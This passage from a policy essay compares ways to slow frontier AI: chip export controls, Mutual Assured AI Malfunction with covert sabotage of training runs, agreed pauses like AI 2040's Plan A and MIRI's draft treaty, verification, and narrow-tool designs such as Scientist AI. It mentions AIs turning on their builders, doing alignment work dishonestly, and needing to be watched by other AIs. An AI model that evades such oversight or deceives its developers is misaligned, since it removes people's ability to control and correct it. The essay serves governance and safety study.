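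China can also withhold exports from the United States. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Beijing instead extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The chip controls have not led to a serious confrontation so far, but they have not set China back by anything close to five years either.

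### Offering access, and sabotage

Denying rivals technology can give them reasons to comply as well as to resist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, even the strongest adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

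The entente could make denial more durable, because a country that gets medicine and growth from the coalition has less need for its own frontier AI. But the strategy requires the coalition to scale up fast, and its purpose is for democracies to prevail, so a leader could follow it fully without ever slowing down. It would help with unsolved alignment only if the coalition at some point stopped using its lead to pull further ahead.

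Plan B in *AI 2040*, which Mowshowitz sums up as fighting China, is a harsher option that relies on covert sabotage attacks against a nuclear power. Eli Lifland estimates that it would lengthen the takeoff by six to eighteen months compared with domestic regulation and export controls. The plan might be worth it if alignment were nearly solved, but it would be hard to justify if the research needed another five years.

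### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states threaten sabotage rather than just carry it out. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

China would have two reasons to fear an American developer handing its research over to AI. If the Americans kept control of the resulting superintelligence, they could use it to develop weapons that overwhelm China. If they lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including China. American promises would not help much, since China could not enforce them afterwards.

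China therefore spies on the project and tells Washington what it will not tolerate. Hendrycks' example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which could set off an intelligence explosion. If the Americans cross the line, China begins with covert sabotage, perhaps by corrupting a training run. It then escalates to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The Americans can back down at every step. The Americans make the same threat to China, so neither side should expect a bid for superintelligence to succeed, and neither should start one.

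For this to work, each side must learn, early enough to act, where the other's large projects are and whether AI has taken over the research there. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible. They say that in most projections a self-improving project takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

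MAIM is an odd use for a lead because it restrains the leader most. It also conflicts with protecting model weights from theft. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and sabotage them without missiles. A leader will have to choose between preventing theft and letting rivals spy on its projects, unless it can let inspectors in by agreement.

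Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more at about 25%, by multiplying three estimates. The first is a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's standing as a great power. The second is a 60% chance that, if so, China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. The third is a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

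The 25% figure seems to understate the chance of a delay and to leave out some of the harm that could come with it. Delaney's second claim already includes the six-month delay, so on the same estimates the chance of a delay is 42%. The 25% covers only the cases in which the United States accepts the delay. In the other 17%, China has attacked and the United States has not backed down.

### Red lines that nobody can see

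MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The threat must be credible, which requires both the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state would gain from the forbidden step, and the state's government must take harms and benefits into account.

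MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of the proposal. AI already helps with AI research and will help a little more each month, so there may never be a day when a rival can say the line has been crossed. A model trained for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research, and it can improve considerably after training. Even its developers have trouble predicting this, and a foreign government has to judge it from outside. MIRI also points out that the proposal is circular, because the threat is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they need inspections to tell when to carry out the threat.

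Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precisely defined threshold. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Minor sabotage could also serve as a warning that a project has gone too far. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but it's less convincing about detection, because a change in who does the research inside a data centre is harder to notice than a power cut.

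Algorithmic progress makes detection harder still. Chips are fairly easy to find, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate from *AI 2040* that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced. But if better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, then after two years a data centre can do what once took eight times as many chips, while looking the same from a satellite. A rival could know where every chip is and still badly misjudge how close their owners are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that MAIM depends on observation that is harder than its proponents admit.

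MIRI would solve this by drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could see such a violation long before it became dangerous. But this line would also forbid a good deal of useful and harmless AI, so governments would agree to it only if they badly wanted a halt.

### Sabotage as a delay, and the risk of war

Sabotage also might not achieve much, because developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy if somebody corrupts a run. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both carry on more slowly. The MIRI author had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missiles stopped AI development.

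MIRI counts this against MAIM, arguing that a state that expects to win world dominance won't give up over a delay. But a leader who wants time for safety research might value the delay. If both sides slow down by half and neither escalates, they gain the kind of time that denial is meant to provide. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The gain is smaller if the sabotage also disrupts safety research or drives projects into secrecy. Past strikes on nuclear programmes suggest that such delays are possible, though the length of the delays they caused is disputed.

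The larger worry is that they would escalate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. He adds that each would study the other's progress "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily attack by mistake.

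Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this describes any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. In their view, states will be tempted to attack anyway, and agreed warnings and inspections at least give them other steps to take first. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. They are probably right that a race that both sides believed was decisive would be dangerous under any doctrine. But Mazarr observes that neither government seems to see the race that way yet, and an official doctrine of pre-emptive sabotage could lead them to.

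An attacker would have to hit nearly every target to end a country's AI programme, but might need to hit only the few largest data centres to delay the next frontier model. This difference is why RAND and Hendrycks can disagree completely about whether the threat is credible.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improves its intelligence, keeps investing in AI, and makes its data centres and wider society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. These may be good plans for avoiding a war, but they don't gain any time for alignment. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is wrong, the leader would still have only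 the same few months to solve alignment under his strategy.

### When the leader uses its margin to go faster

Holding rivals back gives the leader time but doesn't oblige it to use any of that time for safety. According to Johnson, American lawmakers consistently describe dominance in semiconductors as an advantage over rivals like China. The November rule is meant to ensure that companies from countries of concern can't train advanced models on American chips. A government with those aims would naturally use the extra time to extend its lead.

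*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, follows this possibility to its end in a scenario it calls a US National Project, which draws on Amodei and on the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. To succeed, it must stay ahead, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid war, align its systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and not become a tyranny along the way. MIRI compares this with three other scenarios, including one in which countries slow each other down through threats of sabotage:

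| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that bad values or a bad regime become permanent. The ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and MIRI favours the halt, so they are not independent evidence for it. But the comparison between the two forms of denial makes sense, because mutual sabotage slows everyone, including the leader, and so leaves more time for alignment than a national project that slows only its rivals.

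Defenders of denial can reply that a year's lead at least gives the leader the choice to stop, which it wouldn't have with no lead. Greenblatt's version of Plan B assumes that the government chooses safety. The government could commit itself to that choice in advance by passing limits on American developers together with the export controls. This would also make the controls less provocative, since China has less to fear from a rival that is also slowing down than from one that is holding it back in order to dominate it.

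Such a commitment would be hard to make convincing. Delaney suggests that the United States could build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to make a new AI without that safeguard, but doubts that the government would want to restrict itself so tightly.

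## Trading the lead for an agreed pause

A government has trouble convincing its rivals that it will use a lead to work on safety rather than to pull further ahead, so it might do better to trade the lead for an agreed pause. The leader offers to stop developing AI beyond some level, and perhaps to share methods or chips. In return, the rival accepts the same limit, and each side lets inspectors into its data centres to check that it complies.

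Unlike a slowdown by the leader alone, an agreed pause can continue after the rival catches up. But an offer to share methods is worth nothing once the rival has equally good ones. The rival could also break the agreement and keep the leader's methods, a risk the leader wouldn't run by slowing down alone.

### Why each side might hold back if the other does

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best to stay if they expect the other to stay, and to go after the hare if they expect the other to leave.

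In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. If yours builds it and the other doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world that follows. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise that country shapes the world. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the other two.

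If your rival will rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, since being first lowers the risk and gives you a better world. But if your rival will hold back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that.

Carlsmith doesn't put a value on each outcome, but the conclusion depends on these values. Suppose that extinction is worth 0 to a country, a world on its own terms 1, a world on its rival's terms 0.4, and the world in between 0.7. Suppose also that each has an even chance of being first if both rush, and that the rival sees the game the same way from its side. The expected values for either country are then:

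| | The other holds back | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 + half of 0.16 = 0.33 |

This is a stag hunt, because each country's best reply is to do what its rival does, whether that is holding back or rushing. The same risks produce a prisoner's dilemma if the countries loathe each other enough. A country that values a world on its rival's terms at less than about 0.11, hardly more than extinction, should rush even if the rival holds back.

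In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the values in the table, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do so too. Inspections can raise that confidence even if they don't make cheating impossible. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that treats its rival's defection as certain will defect itself, which justifies the rival in defecting too.

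He mentions one case that is more hopeful than a stag hunt and one that is less hopeful. In the first, two superintelligences might be separate dangers, so if both countries build one, the chance of survival could fall to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Rushing against a rival that rushes would then be worth only 0.14, less than the 0.16 from holding back, so neither country should rush at all. In the second, a government doesn't believe in the risk, so it will rush whatever the other side does and won't want a mutual pause.

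### Plan A step by step

The most detailed proposal for such a trade is *AI 2040*'s Plan A. In the scenario, an American president proposes a deal to China in 2029, when AI is about to take over AI research, and China accepts. Neither country trusts the other, so the authors looked for terms that would be safe even if the other side cheated as much as it could. Astral Codex Ten and Hamamoto describe the steps:

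1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design these chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments order them to supply licensed customers only, and send auditors to make sure that they do.
2. They take a census of existing chips. The first companies to declare their holdings are those that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Within a year, the census covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, which is about 2,800 H100s.
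3. They bring the chips into licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors may inspect. During the first year all new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models, and devices in the data centres verify that they aren't training new ones.
4. Training resumes in 2030, and almost all AI research becomes public. Model weights and customers' conversations stay private.
5. Both countries put a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same time and the same rate. Most of the progress comes from larger training runs, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has leaked.
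6. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, they stop raising the ceiling. They keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and set them to work on alignment. In the scenario this takes until about 2040, when a careful approach to superintelligence begins.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved by then. If the agreement breaks down, each government is able to destroy the other's newest data centres.

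Lifland's median estimate is that Plan A has a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25% for a near-full-speed race. But the authors give only a 3% to 15% chance that anything like Plan A will happen.

The plan is weakest on how the two governments would settle disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators consider this too dangerous, but their Chinese counterparts disagree. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that international agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Two countries that can cripple each other's economies would want to know the procedure before signing.

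One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better design, and thought that even muddling through would improve on the present. That is probably true, but the critic also questioned whether anyone would sign, and a promise to muddle through offers little reassurance to a government that is about to put its data centres within its rival's reach.

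### Who gains more from a tie

China has reason to accept a pause because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better than second place if the winner may be able to dominate everyone else. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first if both countries rush. By the same arithmetic as before, the race is then worth 0.43 to the leader and 0.23 to the country behind, while a mutual pause is still worth 0.63 to each. Both gain from pausing, but the country behind gains about twice as much.

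The leader's reasons for trading away its lead have more to do with its own AI than with its rival's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to go off by accident and destroy their owner, but he thinks that under current conditions AIs would probably turn on the people who built them. He also thinks superintelligence could help an American president become a dictator, which a nuclear arsenal can't do. A tie would protect Americans from both dangers and remove China's motive for attacking American data centres.

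These reasons should persuade only a leader that takes the danger seriously. With the values in the table, a country certain to win the race should refuse a tie if it puts the risk from its own superintelligence below 37%. So the leader's beliefs about alignment may matter more than the size of its lead. American officials who think the risk is 5% could rationally turn down Plan A, unless they also think a shared world would be nearly as good as an American one.

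The LessWrong critic doubts that China will see itself as losing. He puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, and says China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. A confident, rising power might not believe that a gap of a few months threatens its future, even if it does. The plan's author concedes that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but says it would strengthen America's, because the side that is falling behind always wants a deal more.

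That reply is correct but incomplete, because both governments have to accept the deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept: access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier at the end. Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman seems right that shared fear of AI doesn't settle who gets what, but the more frightened both sides are, the more willing they will be to accept less than they want.

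### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose a halt instead of a managed increase in AI capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the treaty's articles in full. The United States and China would lead a coalition eventually including nearly every country. Scher and colleagues think the coalition must be this broad because a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

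The treaty caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model at 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer needs approval and monitoring to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and training below that range is unrestricted. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models but would get little that is better.

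A limit on the size of training runs isn't enough, because algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, after five years a legal training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what took 243 times as many at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But without the ban, even ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and no government could or should monitor those.

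Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about half a million dollars' worth, outside a monitored site. If a country went ahead anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project. The restrictions would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest signs such as an alignment field that has solved its problems reliably for several years, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring. They expect this could take decades.

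The two plans differ most in how they treat research. Plan A makes research public so that everyone can see danger coming, while MIRI would outlaw the dangerous part of it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that free publication has driven AI forward, citing Google's paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Kokotajlo answered that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to a stricter version if the political will appeared.

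Plan A and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also differ on who should solve alignment. Plan A relies on AIs of top-human ability to do most of the work. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the first such AIs may be neither aligned nor controllable, and people can't be confident that the AIs would do the work honestly. If they are right, the 2035 pause would begin too late, but if they are wrong, their treaty would forbid the tools that could end the pause soonest. *AI 2040* takes the option of a shutdown seriously, and a reply to its critics said that a shutdown might even be better than Plan A.

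### What inspectors can check

Both plans depend on counting chips, the part of verification closest to being ready. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres whose owners could declare it. They estimate that monitoring hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

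Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, and for now they would probably have to be in the building to find out. Engineers are working on chips that can report their own use over a network, but Scher and colleagues think an owner could evade such a system while the chips' location was unknown, for instance by not installing the update. Astral Codex Ten estimates that monitoring devices good enough for Plan A are one or two years away. The plan also needs equipment that lets an existing data centre run models but not train them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, by one of the plan's authors, says that parts of this work are in progress but more is needed.

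Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that there are workable ways to verify many kinds of agreement, and that research now would make later verification cheaper and less risky for national security. He is less hopeful about verifying AI in mobile devices used in sensitive fields, especially weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. An agreed pause could exclude these devices, but each side would then have to accept that it couldn't inspect AI the other's military might be running.

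Research is much harder to verify than training because a new algorithm can fit in an email. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and they find it somewhat reassuring that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Plan A instead requires researchers to publish. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, says that checking whether a company follows a rule would then be almost trivial, because outsiders could look for themselves.

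Rival states can't currently verify a pause at each other's AI companies. A METR researcher describes preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at the leading companies. Although the companies had volunteered to take part, METR had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss all the material. These companies and their Chinese counterparts seem unlikely to be more open with a rival state's inspectors unless a government forces them.

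Better devices won't remove the need for judgement. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project. Plan A would also reduce privacy. The LessWrong critic says it would let governments read most of what passes through the world's AI systems, at a time when businesses and politicians would be relying on AI advice. The plan's author replied that it would still work with far more of this traffic kept private. If so, the negotiators should write that protection into the agreement from the start, since a government with access to the traffic will be reluctant to give it up.

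### The Baruch Plan

The United States has offered to trade away a lead before. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onwards. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

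Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then arrange controls. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of the year the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

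The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme early, while the Americans kept their bombs until the final stage. The Soviets also expected the West to have a majority in the new authority. The Americans tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, which is unlikely to have helped. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, so he could expect the American monopoly to end without a deal. Historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any plan that let inspectors into the country.

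Plan A avoids some of these mistakes. Both countries stop training in the same year and inspect each other from the beginning, and each regulates its own companies, so other countries can't outvote either of them. But a government that expects to catch up anyway has as little reason to trade as Stalin had, and critics say this is true of China. The main difference from 1946 is that the Americans weren't afraid of their own bombs. A leader that fears its own AI can gain from a pause even if its rival concedes very little.

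Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants President Trump to succeed where Truman failed with the original plan. Kokotajlo prefers the precedent of the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviets spied on the atomic project throughout, yet their staffs were in constant contact because they were fighting the same war. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together like this. The alliance suggests that countries can cooperate despite distrust, but nobody disputed that the allies had a common enemy, while people do dispute the danger from AI.

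### If China catches up and the deal then fails

Plan A's open research gives China the leader's methods, and its division of new chips gives China more computing power. Tom Davidson supports much of the plan, but in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* he worries about what would happen if it collapsed after China had made these gains. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power before the deal, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, which takes China from a tenth of America's computing power to more than half.

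As a remedy, the plan has each country keep roughly its old amount of computing power in cold storage. If both sides destroy the newer data centres when the deal fails, the ratio of computing power goes back to one to ten. Kokotajlo describes the aim as a return to the position before the deal, but this restores only the balance in hardware. China would keep the algorithms and most likely the chip technology. Davidson also doubts that either government would destroy so much of its own and the other's economy. He thinks China could well win the race that followed because of its industrial strength, and that the likely result would be a single global dictator.

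Even so, Davidson calls the objection far from decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination. The earlier figures show how this could be true. Suppose a failed deal cuts the United States' chance of winning the race from 80% to 50%. The value of the race to it then falls from 0.43 to 0.33, while a pause that holds is worth 0.63. On these numbers, the trade is worth making if the deal has a better than one-in-three chance of holding. The threshold would be higher if the later race were also more dangerous, and Davidson expects it to be, because the extra chips would make it much faster. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replies that he exaggerates the speedup, since some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available.

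The objection also assumes that America would keep its lead without a deal. The lead is already small, at three to seven months, and China's progress depends partly on American models and methods. *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project wrote a month after *AI 2040*, suggests that it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it to other countries later. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. Starting with American regulation would let the United States keep more of its lead to bargain with, though it would lose some of that lead if China slowed down less than expected.

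Davidson would like versions of the plan that keep the present balance. He leans towards starting with a freeze on new chips and factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. That should leave America's share of computing power roughly unchanged. But a reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that software is less predictable and much harder to govern than chips, and a freeze would also take away one of China's main reasons to sign.

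### Where governments stand in late 2026

The closest thing to an official proposal is probably British. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that countries must urgently agree on one principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He hopes to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

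Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" under which people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report incidents and outsiders would check that systems are safe, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These measures wouldn't stop anyone from training a more capable model, but they could be useful first steps. MIRI's staged version of its treaty also begins with transparency and confidence-building. Krasodomski (2026) says in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Because Britain has no lead to trade, it can host the negotiations but can't offer much of what either country wants.

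Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a pause because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These are domestic measures, but a president would need a power like this over American companies before offering China a mutual ceiling.

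In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use their existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. This would not commit either country to a pause, but they could start one sooner if they later wanted to.

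China's government has been building its own institutions. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization at a Shanghai conference that Xi opened, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes. The organization's approach is multilateral and oriented towards the Global South, which is quite different from a two-power deal over chips.

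Trump and Xi reached one agreement in Shenzhen in November, that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement does not limit what either country may build, and Washington tightened its chip controls the same month.

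## Deploying only narrow systems and withholding general agents

A company could sell only narrow systems and withhold general agents, the kind that pursue goals on their own. It could do this without a rival's consent, which an agreed pause would require. Unlike a company that stops work altogether, it would still have products to sell and could spend some of the income on safety research.

### The case for selling only tools

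The proposal assumes that the danger comes from a combination of properties, and that most of what people want from AI doesn't require the combination. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) identifies the properties as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at an expert level or better, but can do nothing else. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the most acute risks arise when one system is strong in all three properties. Such a system could replace people outright, and he doubts that anyone could control it.

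*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of general agents. Many of the best existing systems are narrow, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who would gladly use better tools and have barely begun to use the AI that exists. Where one narrow system isn't enough, engineers can connect several with ordinary software. Only the combined system is then both broad and highly capable, and people can watch what passes between its parts.

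According to the chapter, withholding general agents would delay cures for some diseases. But if people wait until they can build general agents safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits eventually, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

The policy also has particular advantages for a leader. Rivals can't train a copy of a general agent on its answers if the public can't use it. Income from narrow products would also make up for some of the lost sales. China has less to fear from an American company that sells medical software than from one that is automating its research with AI, though it might have trouble telling the two apart.

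### Five versions, from Google Maps to Scientist AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised MIRI, as the institute is now called, for assuming that advanced AI must be an agent. Karnofsky co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. An agent would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. He argued that these are separate steps in nearly all software, so developers can leave out the second.

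Karnofsky would therefore allow an AI of any breadth and intelligence, as long as it did not act on its own conclusions. The tool could still take a few safe actions, such as looking up data, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that review was unnecessary. He thought a general tool like this might help so much with alignment that earlier work on the problem would no longer matter.

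Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes more types, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues long-range objectives without waiting for commands. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, isn't designed to pursue goals at all. These are different approaches to keeping control, and Bostrom doesn't propose forbidding any of them. He warns that each type could more or less imitate the others, so all of them could ultimately do the same things. He also thinks that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI.

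Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that general ability does not require a general agent. He describes a growing pool of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. Some services would develop new ones, so the pool could eventually cover every task at a superhuman level without any single system pursuing goals across all of them. Independent services could also test and criticise each other's work. Drexler would allow agents too, as long as their abilities were stable and bounded. He advises against building a self-modifying agent with broad goals, because it would offer little to anyone who already had the services. But he sees "no bright line" between the services and such an agent, and says the services would make a dangerous agent easier to build. He expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it.

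Aguirre turns the idea into proposed law. The requirements rise with the number of properties in which a system is strong:

| System | To train it | To release it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
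| Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, an off-switch nobody can remove, and other safeguards |
| Above 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>20</sup> per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Nobody can currently give the guarantee that Aguirre demands for a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous, so in practice he would forbid its release. He would also make its developers liable for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault, but would exempt developers of weak, narrow or passive systems from this liability. Countries could agree to change the limits on computing power, much as they would under an agreed pause. His training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's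 draft treaty, and he concedes that better algorithms may require lowering it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building AI that is general and intelligent but has no goals. Their "Scientist AI" consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It is meant to have no preferences about the state of the world and no memory of earlier questions. They would also accept narrow agents that are too limited for anyone to lose control of them.

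They expect others to build general agents anyway, so they would use the Scientist AI to check what those agents propose to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent may install it, the Scientist AI estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could keep an AI predictor from acquiring goals. The training data would separate facts from statements. If a company says its product is safe, the data would record only that the company said so, and the predictor would have to infer whether the claim is true. The predictor should then learn to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. Training would also ignore whatever happens after a prediction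 is released, so it would never reward a prediction for changing the world.

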